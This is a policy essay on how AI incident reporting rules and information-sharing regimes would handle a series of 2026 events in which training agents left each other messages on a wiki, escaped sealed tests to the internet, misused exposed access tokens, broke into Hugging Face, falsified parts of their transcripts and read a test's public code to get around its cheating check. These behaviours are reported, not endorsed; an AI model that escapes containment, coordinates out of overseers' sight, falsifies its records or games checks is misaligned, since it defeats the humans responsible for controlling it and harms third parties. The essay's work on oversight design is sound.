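Pooled reports can reveal a rare harm even when most cases go unreported. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a drug causes liver failure in one of every 20,000 people who take it. A trial of 3,000 people has only a 14% chance of including even one case. If a million people then take the drug, it will cause about 50 cases. If 94% of those go unreported, the regulator will receive about three reports. But if only one of those million people would have had liver failure without the drug, the regulator should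 expect 0.06 reports by chance, and the probability of getting three or more is about one in 30,000.

This works much less well for common harms. Suppose 2,000 of the million would have had a heart attack anyway, and the drug raises that to 2,400. At the same reporting rate, reports rise from 120 to 144. A news story that made doctors slightly more likely to report heart attacks would produce the same rise in reports. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, a German study, lists media attention, changes in the law and the age of a drug among the things that can alter reporting, and says their separate effects are impossible to determine.

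A real case followed the first pattern. In trials of a rotavirus vaccine that American regulators approved in 1998, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous folding of the bowel, compared with one of about 4,600 others, a difference that could easily have been chance. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of the condition after vaccination, and health officials suspended use of the vaccine. It took further studies with a comparison group to show that the vaccine was to blame, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October.

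Reports of AI misbehavior may have the same strengths and weaknesses. Leaving messages for other agents on an abandoned wiki is such unusual behavior for an agent that two or three reports should be enough to start a search. If a new model misled its users slightly more often than the last one, voluntary reports would probably not show the increase, and a developer would need to test both models on the same tasks to detect it.

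### What the designs can explain

| System | Receiver | Confidentiality | Compulsion | Feedback | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA, not the regulator | Names removed, selected reports public | Voluntary, with relief from penalties | Alerts, newsletter, public database | Experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics |
| INPO | The industry's own institute | Open to operators, closed to the public | No law requires it, but peers and the insurer expect it | Lessons from events, inspections, grades | Nuclear engineers and staff from other plants |
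| Automated Indicator Sharing | CISA | Companies' names withheld from other agencies unless they agree | Voluntary, with legal protection | An automatic feed with quality scores | Few, since most of the process is automated |
| Side-effect reports in the US | The FDA | Patients' names withheld | Voluntary for doctors and patients, compulsory for manufacturers | Warnings, new labels, withdrawals | Medical reviewers and statisticians |

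The effect of expert analysis is the easiest to document, as in the Gipper case. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA bars its analysts from also working for the FAA or an airline. The cyber exchange relies mostly on automation, and its users complain of missing context. A person who could phone the sender might supply that context, but the comparison is only suggestive because no team of people could read ten million items a year.

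There is also good evidence that legal protection is not enough to keep people sharing. The exchange lost 71% of its participants between 2020 and 2023, while the 2015 act was in force. Protection might still be necessary, and the act's six-week lapse in 2025 could test this if CISA can show how much companies shared before, during and after it.

NASA's independence and the relief from penalties plausibly persuade pilots to report, but this is unproven. Feedback may also encourage them, since a pilot who reads about a corrected chart has reason to think the next report will matter. The roughly 25-fold growth in reports since the 1970s can't establish any of this, because air travel has also grown and online forms have made reporting easier. The FAA had run the program itself too briefly to allow a comparison.

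American drug manufacturers must report the serious side effects they learn about, but they can't report those that no doctor or patient has told them about. A similar duty would be more effective for an AI developer that reads its own logs, because it can find misbehavior without waiting for someone else to report it.

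## AI incident reporting rules and what they would have caught

Drug manufacturers have had to report serious side effects for decades, but AI developers have only recently faced similar duties. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed in January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Legislators wrote these rules before AI agents were known to leave each other messages, so the events of 2026 are a useful test of how early the rules can provide warning.

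### Europe's serious incidents

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. Article 55, in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires these companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. An incident is serious only if it leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

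The Act doesn't say how many days a company has to report an incident. The deadlines come from Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with it. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. It also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including attacks by a model, although the Act's definition does not mention them. After the first report, a company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

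Near misses appear in the code but not in the Act. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that companies have to consider near misses when they look for risks, and reassess their safety plans if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. A near miss can also be a reason to update the report on a model that the company gives the AI Office. The office might therefore hear about a near miss indirectly, or as background to a later serious incident, but companies don't have to report one within a set number of days.

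### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, even if they haven't released it. Models trained with less computing fall outside the law, however capable they are.

The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines with a much higher bar for harm than Europe's definition. Three of the four kinds require harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It could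 cover an early sign of misbehavior because nobody has to be hurt, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. Because they describe risk assessments rather than list events, they could easily leave out an odd message board.

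New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act largely follows California's but gives developers less time. The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Deadline for first report | Receiver | Near misses | Unreleased models | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved | AI Office | Companies consider them but need not report them separately | Disputed | National authorities, and foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement |
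| California's SB 53 | Injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | No | Yes | The governor, the legislature, and state and federal agencies. The public gets anonymized yearly summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No | Yes | The public gets a yearly report |
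| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Flaws, threats and worrying capabilities | None published | Other member companies | Possibly | Possibly | Unclear |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Cyber incidents above set levels of damage | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Government regulators | No | No special rule | Higher-level regulators |

### Voluntary agreements and other countries

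The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has the only agreement in the table that lets companies warn each other directly. The Future of Life Institute could not establish how members use it in practice. Agents reaching the internet from a sealed environment seems to reveal the kind of flaw the agreement covers, but there is no published account of whether OpenAI told the other members about this in May.

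The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. On December 3, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors might find incidents that a company has missed, but neither commitment sets a deadline for reporting them to the government.

Britain has no law that requires AI developers to report misbehavior by their models, and its AI Security Institute relies on voluntary access to test them. China has rules on cyber incidents and also requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to report illegal content they discover. An agent that damaged a network could trigger the cyber rules, but agents that only left each other notes would probably not trigger either requirement.

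### Protection for employees

If a company stays silent, an employee may be the only person who can tell a regulator. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies may not retaliate against them for reporting a danger to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

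An engineer who maintained OpenAI's servers and found the message board might not have been in the protected group. A few notes between agents would also hardly have looked catastrophic. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but the agents' notes may not have broken any law.

The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous online reporting channel in November 2025. But the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act only since August 2, 2026, so anyone who saw the warning signs in May and June did not yet have that protection.

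### Four events put to the test

The next table applies the European and Californian rules to four events from 2026. The dates show when a first report would have been due if the rule covered the event. The European dates assume the five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

| Event | Report to the EU's AI Office? | Report to California's Office of Emergency Services? |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26, an OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Probably not. There was no known serious harm, and the agents were in training | Probably not. If it counted as dangerous deception, by about June 10 |
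| On June 27, OpenAI staff judge an alert to be minor | Probably not. Staff had seen agents only probing OpenAI's own network | Probably not, for lack of injury or evidence of a catastrophic risk |
| In July, OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Disputed. OpenAI learned of its agents' role on July 20, so by July 25 | Probably not, since nobody was hurt. If it counted as dangerous deception, by August 4 |
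| Anthropic's old logs reveal break-ins, the earliest from April | Disputed. Anthropic had found them all by July 24, so by July 29 | Probably not. If they counted as dangerous deception, by August 8 |

The rules did not clearly require OpenAI to tell any regulator in May or June, when a warning would have been most useful. The company had a stronger reason to report in early July, after agents had taken over one of its internal servers. By July 6 it knew that its agents had found the flaw in the server's software. If the takeover was a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code, the deadline for reporting it was July 11, the day the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. A report filed on the deadline would have left the AI Office almost no time to read it or respond.

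The strongest argument for reporting to California emerged only in August, when Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which looks like deceiving the developer. But the falsifications were small, and OpenAI could argue that they did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. It could also argue that a hacking test is designed to provoke such behavior, although ExploitGym was meant to measure attacking software rather than lying about those attacks. If OpenAI first learned of the falsifications from the investigators, its 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen around the start of September.

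### Does the AI Act cover tests?

The two European entries marked "disputed" depend on Article 2(8) of the AI Act. That article exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Much of the misbehavior in 2026 happened during tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the real world but weren't.

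Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, thinks the exclusion plainly applies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say an agent had been put into service because it escaped during development. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), however, consider the break-in reportable in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but warn that future incidents may not be.

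The simplest argument that the Act applies concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face. As the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a lobby group for small technology companies, points out, Sol was already available in Europe. An exclusion for tests before a model's release is hard to apply to a model that is already on sale. But this argument doesn't cover unreleased models, including the one that did much of the hacking. It may also apply to Anthropic's case, which involved Claude Opus 4.7, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, but only if Opus 4.7 was already on the European market when the break-in happened.

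Another argument is that the escape itself brings a model under the Act. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison makes sense as policy, but the Act doesn't mention escapes. It defines placing a model on the market as making it available for distribution or use in the course of business, which doesn't obviously describe a model that breaks out against its developer's wishes.

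The broadest argument is that a company can put a model on the market merely by using it internally. The Commission told MLex (2026) that this was possible and that it would judge each incident separately. The Act's preamble gives this view some support. It excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, which implies that some internal uses do count. Apollo Research argues in a memo that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally. A test run before any such deployment is harder to describe as use.

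Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging each case separately does not give companies enough legal certainty. He said lawmakers would need to update the Act if the exclusion covers escaped models. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, a company that finds something odd during training has a reasonable legal argument for not reporting it.

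### What the companies reported

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Accounts differ on whether it also reported its agents' takeover of the German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed in early September that a report had arrived but would not say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki takeover. Both outlets refer to the same Commission remark, that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one of them may have misunderstood what Regnier confirmed.

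If OpenAI did file a report on the wiki, it may have done more than the law required. Hennis can't find a category in the Act's definition that fits, since nobody died and no infrastructure stopped working. He suggests that OpenAI had just promised to disclose more and would have looked bad relying on a narrow reading of the law. Reporting a doubtful case also carries less legal risk than companies might fear, because under the code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

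A third case was not formally reported. In September, independent security researchers wrote that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no incident report. If OpenAI's account is correct, it may not have been required to file one.

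Much less is known about filings elsewhere. Anthropic has not said whether it filed a formal report on its break-ins with the AI Office. Reports to California are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't check whether either company filed one there.

### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission was talking to both companies by August 1, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The next day it gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early September it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies.

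OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies requests (Constantin 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews). The first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On October 9 the Commission also convened its scientific panel, a group of independent experts who have signed confidentiality declarations, for a special meeting on losses of control. According to Bot Mutiny, the experts were concerned that many incidents may go unreported.

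Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. In early December, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not found that either company broke the law.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, so the investigations may not depend on whether anyone filed a report late. Article 55 partly supports this, because it requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its release or use. A company could therefore have had a duty to prevent the break-in even if it had no duty to report it. But Scannell's objection still applies, because the exclusion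 for testing covers the whole Act, not just its reporting rules.

### When does a company know?

The European and Californian reporting periods both start when a company learns of an incident, so companies that seldom check their logs get more time. Anthropic faced no deadline before it discovered its break-ins, and it might still have no duty to report them if it had not searched its logs in July.

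The European code reduces this problem slightly by requiring companies to monitor their models after release. Hennis notes that the methods it lists include watching public forums and software repositories. Such searches could have found the agents' posts on the German wiki, but the code lets companies choose other methods.

When teams report separately, it is harder to say when a company learned of something. By July 5, three groups at OpenAI each held part of the evidence, and it is unclear whether the company "knew" what they knew collectively. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about a bank's failure to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, an American appeals court let the jury treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to combine employees' knowledge, especially when a case depends on intent. No court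 is known to have applied the idea to an AI incident law. If one did, companies would have a strong reason to compare reports from different teams, because keeping the teams apart would no longer delay the reporting deadline.

In New York, the period for reporting an incident begins only when a company determines that one has occurred. An honest mistake in judgment, like the one OpenAI's staff made on June 27, could therefore prevent it from ever beginning.

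### Where reports go, and where they don't

Even a report filed on time may not reach the person who could understand it. If both companies had reported their break-ins to the AI Office, it could have compared them by the end of July. But the results would not automatically have reached California, and SB 53 does not require the state to tell the EU what it receives. The EU can share confidential material with foreign regulators only under a confidentiality agreement, which protects trade secrets but takes time to negotiate.

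Victims of an AI incident report it separately from the developer. Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record. A company that loses Europeans' personal data generally has 72 hours after noticing to tell a data protection authority, which is separate from the AI Office. In October the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, demanded documents on safety incidents from both developers, according to an Axios report summarized by Bot Mutiny. Each agency has a sensible reason to ask for its own information, but splitting the information among agencies could recreate the silos that separated OpenAI's teams.

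Reports about classified systems may not reach any of these agencies. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. If Claude misbehaved on a Pentagon network, neither law would likely require a report.

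## Designing a regime: what to report, to whom, and who may see it

The laws of 2026 mostly have companies report harm to governments. Anthropic's search that July began instead with a rough description published by another developer. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns that confusing them can produce rules too broad to act on. Shortening the recognition delay probably takes both, because a company can search its own logs faster than a regulator can, but a rival company has no authority to stop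 its tests.

### How serious an event must be

The main argument for a low reporting threshold is that precursors tend to do little harm, so a rule that applies only after harm will miss most of them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most official definitions of an AI incident require actual harm, while the public AI Incident Database also accepts near misses. AI has no widely used equivalent of aviation's system for collecting near misses.

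The argument for a high reporting threshold is that trivial reports make important ones harder to find. Suppose a monitor had checked the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched in July, caught all six that led to break-ins, and wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000. It would have raised 141 false alarms, and only 4% of its flags would have been real cases. One company can read 147 transcripts, but a regulator could not read every flag from every developer's ordinary traffic. Even a correct flag may mean little. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that researchers who looked closely at alarming behavior by models have mostly found benign explanations.

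A reporting threshold based on the kind of behavior, regardless of harm, would ease this conflict. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists planned triggers for internal escalation, including attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security controls. A developer could report the first case of each new kind within days and send monthly counts of the repeats. Staff would need to be able to apply the list without a lawyer, because people still notice much of what monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

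### Compulsory or voluntary

As in aviation and medicine, voluntary reports can reveal a new danger but can't show how common it is. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two records of self-driving car accidents. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions and also records the miles driven, so researchers can calculate a collision rate. The AI Incident Database, which relies on media coverage, had 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. For AI agents, the equivalent of miles driven might be the number of runs.

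A legal duty, however, has to define what it covers, and a company's lawyers may read the definition narrowly. In a voluntary exchange, an engineer can ask whether anyone else has seen something odd without first deciding that it is an incident. A regime could therefore require companies to report a short list of behaviors and keep a voluntary channel for everything else.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes a strong compulsory version, in which a developer would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then demand enough information to investigate, and could order all relevant developers to change their security and safety procedures. One company's accident could therefore lead to fixes at several others. But the 24-hour deadline would not have helped on June 27, because OpenAI's on-call staff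 did not think they had discovered anything serious.

A duty to report that begins only when a company discovers an incident also gives companies a reason not to look. Legislators could reduce this incentive by requiring developers to keep logs, monitor their agents and disclose what share of runs they monitored. An auditor could plant a few fake escapes in a company's test environments and publish how many the company caught. OpenAI is adding automated probes that test its own detection in a similar way.

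### Regulator, neutral body or industry center

A regulator can compel answers, compare companies and obtain security clearances for its staff. Its main weakness is a lack of expertise, which CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes as concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tries to catch up. Companies may also fear what a regulator will do with their reports. On June 12, 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take down its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the trigger was only a narrow way around the models' safeguards. A company that finds a similar weakness might hesitate to tell the government about it.

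An industry center would send warnings directly to the people who can search their own logs. The Frontier Model Forum already has a sharing agreement, but the Future of Life Institute notes that it covers only risks to national security and public safety, so agents swapping test answers might fall outside it. The Forum's *Progress Update* announces plans to try sharing with non-member companies and to circulate material too hazardous to publish. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for a separate information-sharing center for AI security, which was still being planned when Cybersecurity Dive reported on it. The objection to any industry center is that its members might keep embarrassing cases among themselves, with or without an agreement to do so.

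Competition law is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. The forum's members have an agreement to exchange findings, although the website of the Frontier Security Institute, a proposed clearinghouse between labs and the US government, refers to labs that "cannot legally exchange findings". Competition law mainly restricts rivals from coordinating prices, output or release dates. A note saying that agents escaped from a test contains nothing about prices. In 2014 the two US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. An agreement among labs to pause training would be riskier. Unless Congress grants an exemption, a center could circulate descriptions of incidents and let each lab decide what to do.

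A neutral body avoids both the regulator's threat of punishment and the industry's self-interest. The Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for a federal hub, probably at NIST, that would take reports from companies, researchers and the public. The hub would offer confidentiality and let only government agencies see sensitive technical details. NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, which might encourage frank reporting, as NASA's independence seems to do in aviation. But NIST also couldn't make a company answer its questions.

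### What outsiders may see

Publication lets people outside the industry check their own systems, as the owners of the hijacked wikis could have done. It also gives a company less say over what counts as news. CNAS (2026) warns that the incidents known to policymakers and the public may be only "the tip of the iceberg". Even people in the industry could not get details quickly. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) appeared three days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, and the company's technical report came out 33 days after that.

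The strongest reason for confidentiality is the information hazard, which extends beyond unpatched flaws. A description of how an agent evaded a monitor could help other agents do the same, because models can read it too. OpenAI found that some agents, once they reached the internet, read the research paper and public code for the test they were taking and learned how the published version checked for cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face partly to get around that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents gained nothing.

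Much of this hazard disappears if a report describes what an agent did but not how. For example, "Agents in a sealed test reached the internet through a shared internal service" gives another lab something to look for without naming the software or the flaw. A search based on a vaguer description is slower and may miss cases, but Anthropic found its break-ins with little more information than this.

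Summaries, like yes-or-no verdicts, leave out whatever their writers don't yet know is important. Full logs let investigators check whether the agents were honest, as Wijk and colleagues did. OpenAI says the tampering it observed did not alter the logs that its monitors read. But full logs may contain customers' data, passwords and trade secrets, and whoever collects them from several labs becomes an attractive target. METR, which already receives confidential material from developers, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

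A sensible compromise is for organizations to send summaries to a central office and keep the logs on site. The law would require them to preserve the logs and let authorized investigators read them there. A break-in at the central office would then expose mostly summaries.

### Safe harbor or liability

A candid report can become evidence against its author. In the week OpenAI published its technical report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company about the break-in, and other states had asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company lawyer who expects this will advise staff to write less down, so fewer reports will reach anyone.

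However, liability also gives companies a reason to prevent accidents and victims a way to recover their losses. A blanket safe harbor would let a careless developer escape liability by reporting an accident promptly.

Legislators could bar plaintiffs from showing the report to a jury while still letting them demand the logs and question the staff in discovery. Under a comparable American rule for air crashes, courts may not admit the NTSB's final report in a suit for damages, though they may admit its investigators' factual reports. The protection could exclude deliberate concealment, late reports and faults that a company had already reported and failed to fix. Companies would still have some reason to stay quiet, because regulators could use a report to decide where to look.

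### Warning levels and private counts

People who receive the reports need a way to say how serious the behavior is. The Institute for Security and Technology designed its five warning levels for this purpose, modeling them partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels. Level 1 covers behavior seen only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 covers isolated cases in real use. Signs of level 3 include a consistent pattern across deployments, two of the institute's seven indicators in one system, or behavior that is growing more frequent or sophisticated. At level 4, incidents are widespread, three indicators appear in a single case, a system strategically conceals what it is doing, or someone suffers measurable harm. In the institute's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the framework, says the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

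The framework is hard to apply to what OpenAI's team saw in May. Unauthorized internet access fits one indicator, the acquisition of resources without permission. The message board fits another, because the institute counts coordination between AI systems that evades human control as a form of manipulation. Two indicators together point to level 3, but the agents were in training, which points to level 1, so someone would have to judge which level applies. Abraham and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own scale for AI hazards. They found that statistical models alone could not apply it reliably, and they recommend panels of experts who use the models as an aid.

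Panels can compare deployments only if they have information about several. Cryptography offers a way to count cases without revealing which lab had them. Suppose labs A, B and C have seen two, zero and four cases of a behavior. Each splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others. Lab A might split 2 into 7, −9 and 4, lab B might split 0 into −3, 5 and −2, and lab C might split 4 into 1, 6 and −3. Each lab then adds the pieces it holds and announces the result. Lab A has 7, −3 and 1, which makes 5, while lab B gets 2 and lab C gets −1. The three results add up to 6, the true total, but no lab has learned another's count. (A real system would draw the pieces from a very large range so that they give nothing away.)

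In the earlier example of ten labs, the analyst who received every case raised the alarm when the total reached eight. This method would trigger the same alarm without any lab handing over a case. A related technique, private set intersection, lets two organizations find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the other entries. On July 17, OpenAI and Hugging Face could have used it to compare OpenAI's server names with the names in the attackers' traces. If Hugging Face had already found the server's name, the comparison would have revealed the match that day.

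Both methods require participants to know what they are counting or matching, so they are poorly suited to a behavior nobody has described. They also can't detect a lab that enters zero because it never looked. With only two labs, each could work out the other's count by subtracting its own from the total.

### Investigators and a risk council

Explaining misbehavior requires investigating cases as well as counting them. In July 2026 METR called on developers to log serious misbehavior systematically and to let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst cases. According to The Decoder, these investigators would try to find out what drove an agent's behavior, which parts of its training rewarded it, and whether the planned fix would work. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A full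 investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

OpenAI's August inquiry fell well short of this. The investigators could not run the main model involved because the company had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* saw no good reason to lock the company's researchers out permanently. Keeping a dangerous model offline is reasonable, but investigators need a secure way to test it. Even a perfect investigation would come too late to speed up recognition of the incident that prompted it, so its value lies in helping other developers recognize the same fault.

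Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, wants the government to start earlier. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), she proposes a weekly council of technical leaders from AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including intelligence about foreign models, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was. A classified assessment would go to one White House official with the authority to order more testing or call an emergency response. Easterly says this would require no new agency or law. Hersman makes a related argument for a center that would combine information about AI threats.

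The council's strength is that one person would have to decide what to do. No one had that duty before September 11. But most of the engineers who could search a lab's logs would not be allowed to read a classified assessment, and the company representatives could report only what they knew. If the council had met on July 6, OpenAI's delegate might honestly have described a compromised server without mentioning a message board.

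### A design in four tiers

The table sketches one way to combine these ideas. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Tier | What people share | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside each lab | Every report of listed or puzzling behavior, from every team | Two or three named staff who can stop a run | The same day |
| Notice to labs | A short description of the behavior, without exploit details | All frontier labs and the cleared team | Within five days of the first sighting |
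| Full records | Logs, transcripts, flaws and the names of those affected | A small cleared team, working at the lab | On request |
| Public summary | What happened, who suffered harm and what has changed | Everyone | After repair, or after 90 days with hazardous details removed |

The named staff should include a security engineer and someone who studies model behavior, so that each can notice what the other might dismiss. Either could stop a run, but both would have to approve a restart. OpenAI says it is setting clearer rules on who may stop a run or approve its restart, so this tier is close to what it already plans.

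A notice to other labs might read: "During training, agents left each other messages on a shared internal service, and some reached the internet without permission." Each lab would have two weeks to look for similar cases in its own past work and report how many it found, privately if it preferred. The deadline for sending a notice would run from the moment any employee saw the behavior, so a company could not delay it by keeping its teams from sharing information. Hundreds of people would read the notices, so they should contain nothing that would do much damage if leaked.

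In this design, only the cleared team could compare commercial and classified cases. If a Pentagon analyst reported that a model had dropped a warning from a summary, the team could check whether commercial users had seen the same problem. It would then have a duty to write an unclassified description for the developer, because otherwise its findings would stay within the team.

### The signs of May and June, replayed

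| Sign | What the design would probably have changed | How it could still have failed |
|---|---|---|
| May 12: the first note between agents | Nothing | Nobody is known to have seen it |
| Around May 26: the message board and internet access | The named staff would have heard that day, and other labs by May 31 | The team might have thought it a curiosity and told nobody |
| June 21: someone at OpenAI apparently visits the German wiki | The named staff could have connected it with the board | The visitor might have treated it as a research question |
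| June 27: agents probe the network | Someone who knew about May would have reviewed the decision to continue | The reviewer might have agreed with the on-call staff |

Required reporting would have helped most with the May sighting. Any sensible list of behaviors to report would have included unauthorized internet access, so the team would not have needed to judge how much it mattered. Few people before that spring would have thought to list messages between agents, so the board would probably have reached the named staff only because the team saw it alongside the internet access. A description of the board would then have been on file, which would have made the wiki easier to recognize in June.

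A look-back review at OpenAI in early June might also have found a more serious incident from May 26, when agents used six access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. The agents used the tokens to create a repository on the site and build a small program there that relayed their traffic to the internet. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in, but it was unauthorized use of other people's accounts on the same platform. OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face roughly a month before the attack. At Anthropic, a search by mid-June could have found the April break-in almost six weeks sooner.

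The design would do much less to prevent the mistake of June 27, because the on-call staff already knew about the board and the probing. A second opinion from someone who knew about the internet access in May might have changed their minds, but the named staff would have been under the same pressure to finish the tests. A rule requiring a pause whenever agents are found probing a network would depend less on anyone's judgment, but it would also interrupt many harmless hacking tests.

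### Costs and opponents

The searches need not take much staff time. If six labs each received two notices a month and each search took two people two days, the total would be 576 working days a year, or about two and a half full-time jobs across the industry. The computing needed to read hundreds of thousands of transcripts could cost far more, and so could the pauses. OpenAI describes its repairs after the break-in as bringing "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

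*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible projects with help from more than 20 experts from industry, government and other organizations. Sharing information and incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Several of the report's lead writers work for Irregular, the testing company involved in the 2026 incidents, and the report discloses that Irregular could profit from some of the recommendations.

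Executives with a release date to meet would probably resist giving two employees the power to stop a run. Company lawyers would object to a deadline that starts before anyone has established what happened. Victims and state attorneys general might oppose limits on the use of reports in court, and journalists would have reason to object to a 90-day wait. Intelligence agencies would be reluctant to open their files to a team that also visits private companies.

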